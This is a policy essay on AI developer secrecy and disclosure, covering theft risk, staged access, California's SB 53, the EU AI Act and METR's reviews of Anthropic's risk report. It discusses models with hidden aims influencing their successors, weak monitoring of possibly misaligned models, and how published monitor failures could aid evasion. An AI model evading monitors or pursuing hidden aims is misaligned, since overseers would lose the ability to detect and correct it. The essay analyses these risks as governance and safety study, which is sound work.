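Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument most directly in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a company builds an AI as capable as the best human experts and tells almost nobody, the few people who know must judge whether it is safe. They are likely to be overworked and committed to the project, and most of the world's experts can't help because they don't know the system exists. Kokotajlo also argues that whoever controls such a system could gain a huge advantage over everybody else before anyone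 outside could object.

Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describe how this could happen gradually in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Companies tend to use their best models internally before selling them, and AI research is one of the most valuable uses. If the models speed up that research, each one helps to build a better successor, while the products on sale give outsiders less and less idea of what the company has. A model with hidden aims could influence the design of later models without anyone outside noticing. Even if the company behaved well, it could gain more power than any government had realised.

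Both arguments are about what a model can do and how its developer is using it, and neither requires a company to publish weights or training methods. The Apollo paper suggests giving particular information to particular people, such as government agencies, rather than telling the public everything. It also suggests internal rules on who may use a model and for what.

The main weakness is the assumption that outsiders would put the knowledge to good use. A government that learns of a very powerful model might take it over or race to build its own. METR's reviews offer some support for the assumption, because those outsiders did find faults in Anthropic's reasoning. But METR is a small group of specialists whom Anthropic chose to let in, so its record is weak evidence of what a rival government would do.

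### The case for holding back

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that sharing research narrows the gap between competitors, which is mostly good for the public in the short run. It becomes a problem near the end of a race to build a very powerful system. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months to fix a safety problem, but if it has published everything, a rival may be only a few weeks behind and it may feel unable to stop. Bostrom still favoured openness that lets outsiders supervise a project's aims and contribute to its safety work.

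Aschenbrenner argued much more bluntly in *Situational Awareness* that the leading laboratories protected their research so badly that they were in effect handing it to China, and that a few key methods could be worth as much as an enormous increase in computing power. If so, a careless technical post could do more harm than the theft of a model.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe give the most useful test, which is whether defenders can act on what they learn from a publication and whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, in which case withholding it gains nothing. Computer security experts usually favour disclosure because a flaw has an owner who can fix it and send the fix to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this approach suits AI research, because some misuses of AI, such as more persuasive scams, exploit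 people rather than software and have no patch.

Glasswing's results make their doubt look stronger. Seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them, even though software should be the easiest case for disclosure. An announcement reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, but defenders may need months to make repairs.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes unreleased models as the most important thing to protect. China could use a stolen one for hacking, or to produce training data and smaller copies. But the piece also recommends that companies tell the US government more about these models, because otherwise Chinese hackers might know more about them than American officials do.

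People on both sides would keep weights and most methods secret, and would tell at least some outsiders what the models can do. They disagree mainly about whether to tell the general public too, and how soon.

### What each kind of information is worth

The table compares the kinds of information an AI company might publish. The last column suggests who could use the information if the company didn't make it public.

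| Information | Public benefit | Use to an attacker | Narrower audience that might suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a capability | Defenders learn what to prepare for, and lawmakers what to regulate | Shows that the goal is within reach and who has reached it | Affected software companies, governments and an outside evaluator, for some months |
| Test scores | Buyers can compare models, and experts can check boasts | Helps in choosing which model to steal or copy | Evaluators and government testers, for the most dangerous skills |
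| Method | Other researchers can test it and build on it | Improves every later model the thief trains | Evaluators bound to secrecy; other developers, for safety techniques |
| Weights | Anyone can study, adapt and run the model | Provides a working copy without the developer's monitoring | Approved researchers using the developer's own machines |
| Location and staff | Neighbours can judge noise, power use and pollution; people know who is responsible | Offers sites to attack and people to trick or recruit | Planning authorities, utilities and emergency services |
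| Security weaknesses | Customers can protect themselves and judge the company | Provides a way in until somebody fixes it | The people who can fix it, and a government agency |
| Release date | Customers and defenders can plan | Shows when to have accounts and resellers ready | Launch partners, governments and large software companies |
| Timeline claim | Governments and workers can prepare years ahead | Helps a thief little, but may persuade a rival state to start a programme | Probably none, because the planning itself is public |

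The case for secrecy is clearest for weights and unfixed weaknesses, at least for a dangerous model, because a thief would gain a great deal at once and a small group with access can do most of the useful work. A weakness becomes safer to describe once somebody has fixed it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off in 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap had closed in April, so the disclosure embarrassed the company but gave nobody a way to exploit it.

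The existence of a capability is the hardest item to weigh, because the same news helps both browser makers and criminals. Telling browser makers privately first helps, but only until the news gets out.

Scores fall somewhere in between. A company can announce that a model has passed a danger threshold without demonstrating the attack, though experts then have less to check. A developer can't sensibly limit the audience for timeline claims, but it can give its evidence and a range of dates, which would make a rival less likely to cite a single alarming year in a budget request.

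### A break-even sum

Suppose that a company's model and methods are worth $10 billion, and that announcing a new capability raises the chance of somebody stealing them by 0.1 percentage points a year. The expected cost is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

The announcement is worth making if it does more than $10 million of good in that year. Otherwise, the company should stay quiet or tell fewer people. These figures are illustrative.

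The arithmetic is trivial, but nobody has measured the 0.1. The expected cost changes in proportion to it.

| Rise in the yearly chance of theft | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | $100,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | $1 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 million |
| 1 percentage point | $100 million |

If the announcement is worth $30 million to the public, it breaks even when it raises the company's yearly risk of a breach by 0.3 percentage points. One possible estimate of the increase comes from the study of annual reports by Ettredge and colleagues, in which companies that mentioned trade secrets were about 30% more likely to suffer a breach. If the company's yearly risk was 1%, a 30% increase adds 0.3 points and the announcement breaks even. If the risk was 5%, the same increase adds 1.5 points and costs $150 million. If the only capable thief is an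 intelligence service that already has the company on its list, the increase is close to zero and the announcement costs almost nothing. All three assumptions are defensible. The 30% figure is also shaky, because it partly reflects having secrets and not just mentioning them.

Better records of attempted break-ins would help, but there are too few leading AI developers, perhaps a dozen, to measure the effect of announcements directly. Distinguishing a yearly theft risk of 1% from one of 1.1% by counting thefts, at the usual statistical standards, would require about 160,000 company-years of data with announcements and as many without.

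If the theft would have happened a year later anyway, the $10 billion overstates the loss from the announcement, which is one year's lead and not the whole value of the model. The company also doesn't bear all of the loss, because a stolen model without safeguards could hurt people who were never its customers. Most of the $30 million benefit goes to outsiders too. A company that considers only its own gains and losses could therefore easily announce too much or too little.

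### Securing, delaying, briefing and staging

A company can secure its model before it announces anything. In the first example above, the company could justify spending up to $10 million a year on extra protection if it fully cancelled the added risk. But defences against the most capable states take years to build, and the leading laboratories reportedly haven't got past the third of RAND's five security levels.

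Delay works well for a single software flaw, because publishing is safe once the flaw is repaired. There is no comparable point at which it becomes safe to disclose a model's general skill at hacking. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within six to 18 months, after which its silence would have protected very little. Waiting also carries a risk, because others, including attackers, may find the same flaws first. Garrity had warned that this became more likely the longer Anthropic withheld its findings. By September, 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had been patched before the company reported them. Over the next two months, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600.

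Publishing hashes makes Anthropic's delayed disclosure of findings a little more honest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash from its ledger, so it can't quietly drop findings that turn out to be wrong. The hashes don't help defenders before the findings are disclosed.

A private briefing is fast and can cover details that would be reckless to publish. But the company decides whom to invite, and will naturally think of officials and customers it already knows. Attendees can't easily compare notes with outside experts. A briefing also stops being private as the list grows, and news of Mythos got out before the launch even though no briefing had leaked.

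Staged access means giving a model to a few trusted users first, and to others later or in weaker versions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three access levels for security professionals. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, the safeguards at the lowest level, Defense Access, blocked 46. At the next level, Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Protection at that level therefore comes almost entirely from checking who the users are.

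Such checks can fail, as they did when the forum group reached Mythos through a contractor's access. Each new partner is another possible way in. Staging also favours large companies with lawyers and security teams over volunteers who maintain software those companies depend on, although Anthropic says it prioritises maintainers of critical open-source software.

Staged access does give developers time to build safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, it would have had to do that work while attackers were already using the model.

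### What the law requires and lets companies withhold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes those assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

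Under the law, the more sensitive information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. They must also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public has no right to see these reports or summaries under the state's public records law.

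SB 53 allows companies to redact what they publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require companies to reveal their weights or training methods.

California requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell the state that a spy had copied its model. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested dropping that condition and requiring developers to report any theft of weights to a federal agency.

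The European Union's AI Act also gives officials more information than the public. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office. For models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that by default includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, developers must also notify the Commission, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

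A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They also notify the Office of any serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

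Both systems therefore already separate audiences roughly as the table suggests, but they are much vaguer about how anyone outside the government could tell whether a company has redacted too much.

### What METR saw that the public didn't

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave a low rating to the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The company published one version of the report and gave METR a fuller internal one.

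METR's best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

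Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold those examples. A detailed account of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it, and future models may learn from whatever is on the internet. But the redaction also left ordinary readers with too favourable a view of one of the company's main protections.

Under the sensible standard in Anthropic's June proposal, a reader of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who had seen everything. The August report arguably met this standard for the conclusion, since METR also judged the risk to be "low", but it did worse on the reasoning. A reader who trusted the monitoring would have expected the risk to stay low as models improved, while METR's reasoning implies that it may not.

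METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish this. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions. Anthropic had previously let METR see five passages missing from the public version of another report, according to METR (2026). METR obtained better terms for a November review of a different section. Anthropic could still redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

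Such an arrangement gives the public much of the value of full disclosure while revealing very little to attackers. It depends on an evaluator that is competent, independent and able to keep secrets, and it makes the evaluator's computers a target as well.

### Model 2

The same August report disclosed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, which it called Model 2 and judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 but weaker in some areas. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and producing data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

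The disclosure could interest a thief, since Banerjee and The Cipher Brief both expect a foreign state to most want an unreleased model that helps with AI research. Rivals also learned from it that Anthropic's products weren't quite its best work. One commentator promptly told Axios that Anthropic might reach artificial general intelligence first if it didn't pause while others slowed down.

On the other hand, Model 2 is what Kokotajlo and the Apollo researchers were worried about, a leading model used inside a company where nobody else can test it. Anthropic added that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Lawmakers would want to know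 that, and they couldn't have learned it from the products on sale.

The law probably didn't force Anthropic to tell the public. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a model, but only a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It is unclear how far the EU's rules apply to a model that is never put on the market. Even Anthropic's own proposal would cover internal models only if they were "substantially riskier" than those on sale, and Model 2 may not have been. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company revealed a good deal in the report that it didn't have to.

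Anthropic could have told only the government and METR. That would have hidden the model from thieves who rely on the news, but they could not have stolen it anyway. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and a competent intelligence service would have assumed that any leading laboratory does the same. The report also disclosed only Model 2's existence, rough strength and uses, and did not describe how Anthropic had built it. The disclosure therefore probably added little to the risk of theft.

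The balance would change if the next such model were far ahead of anything on sale. A foreign intelligence service might not have guessed that it existed, and the news could prompt a theft or a rival programme. The public would also have much more reason to want to know. Anthropic could tell governments and an evaluator immediately, and the public after a fixed delay. The evaluator could object if Anthropic kept extending the delay.
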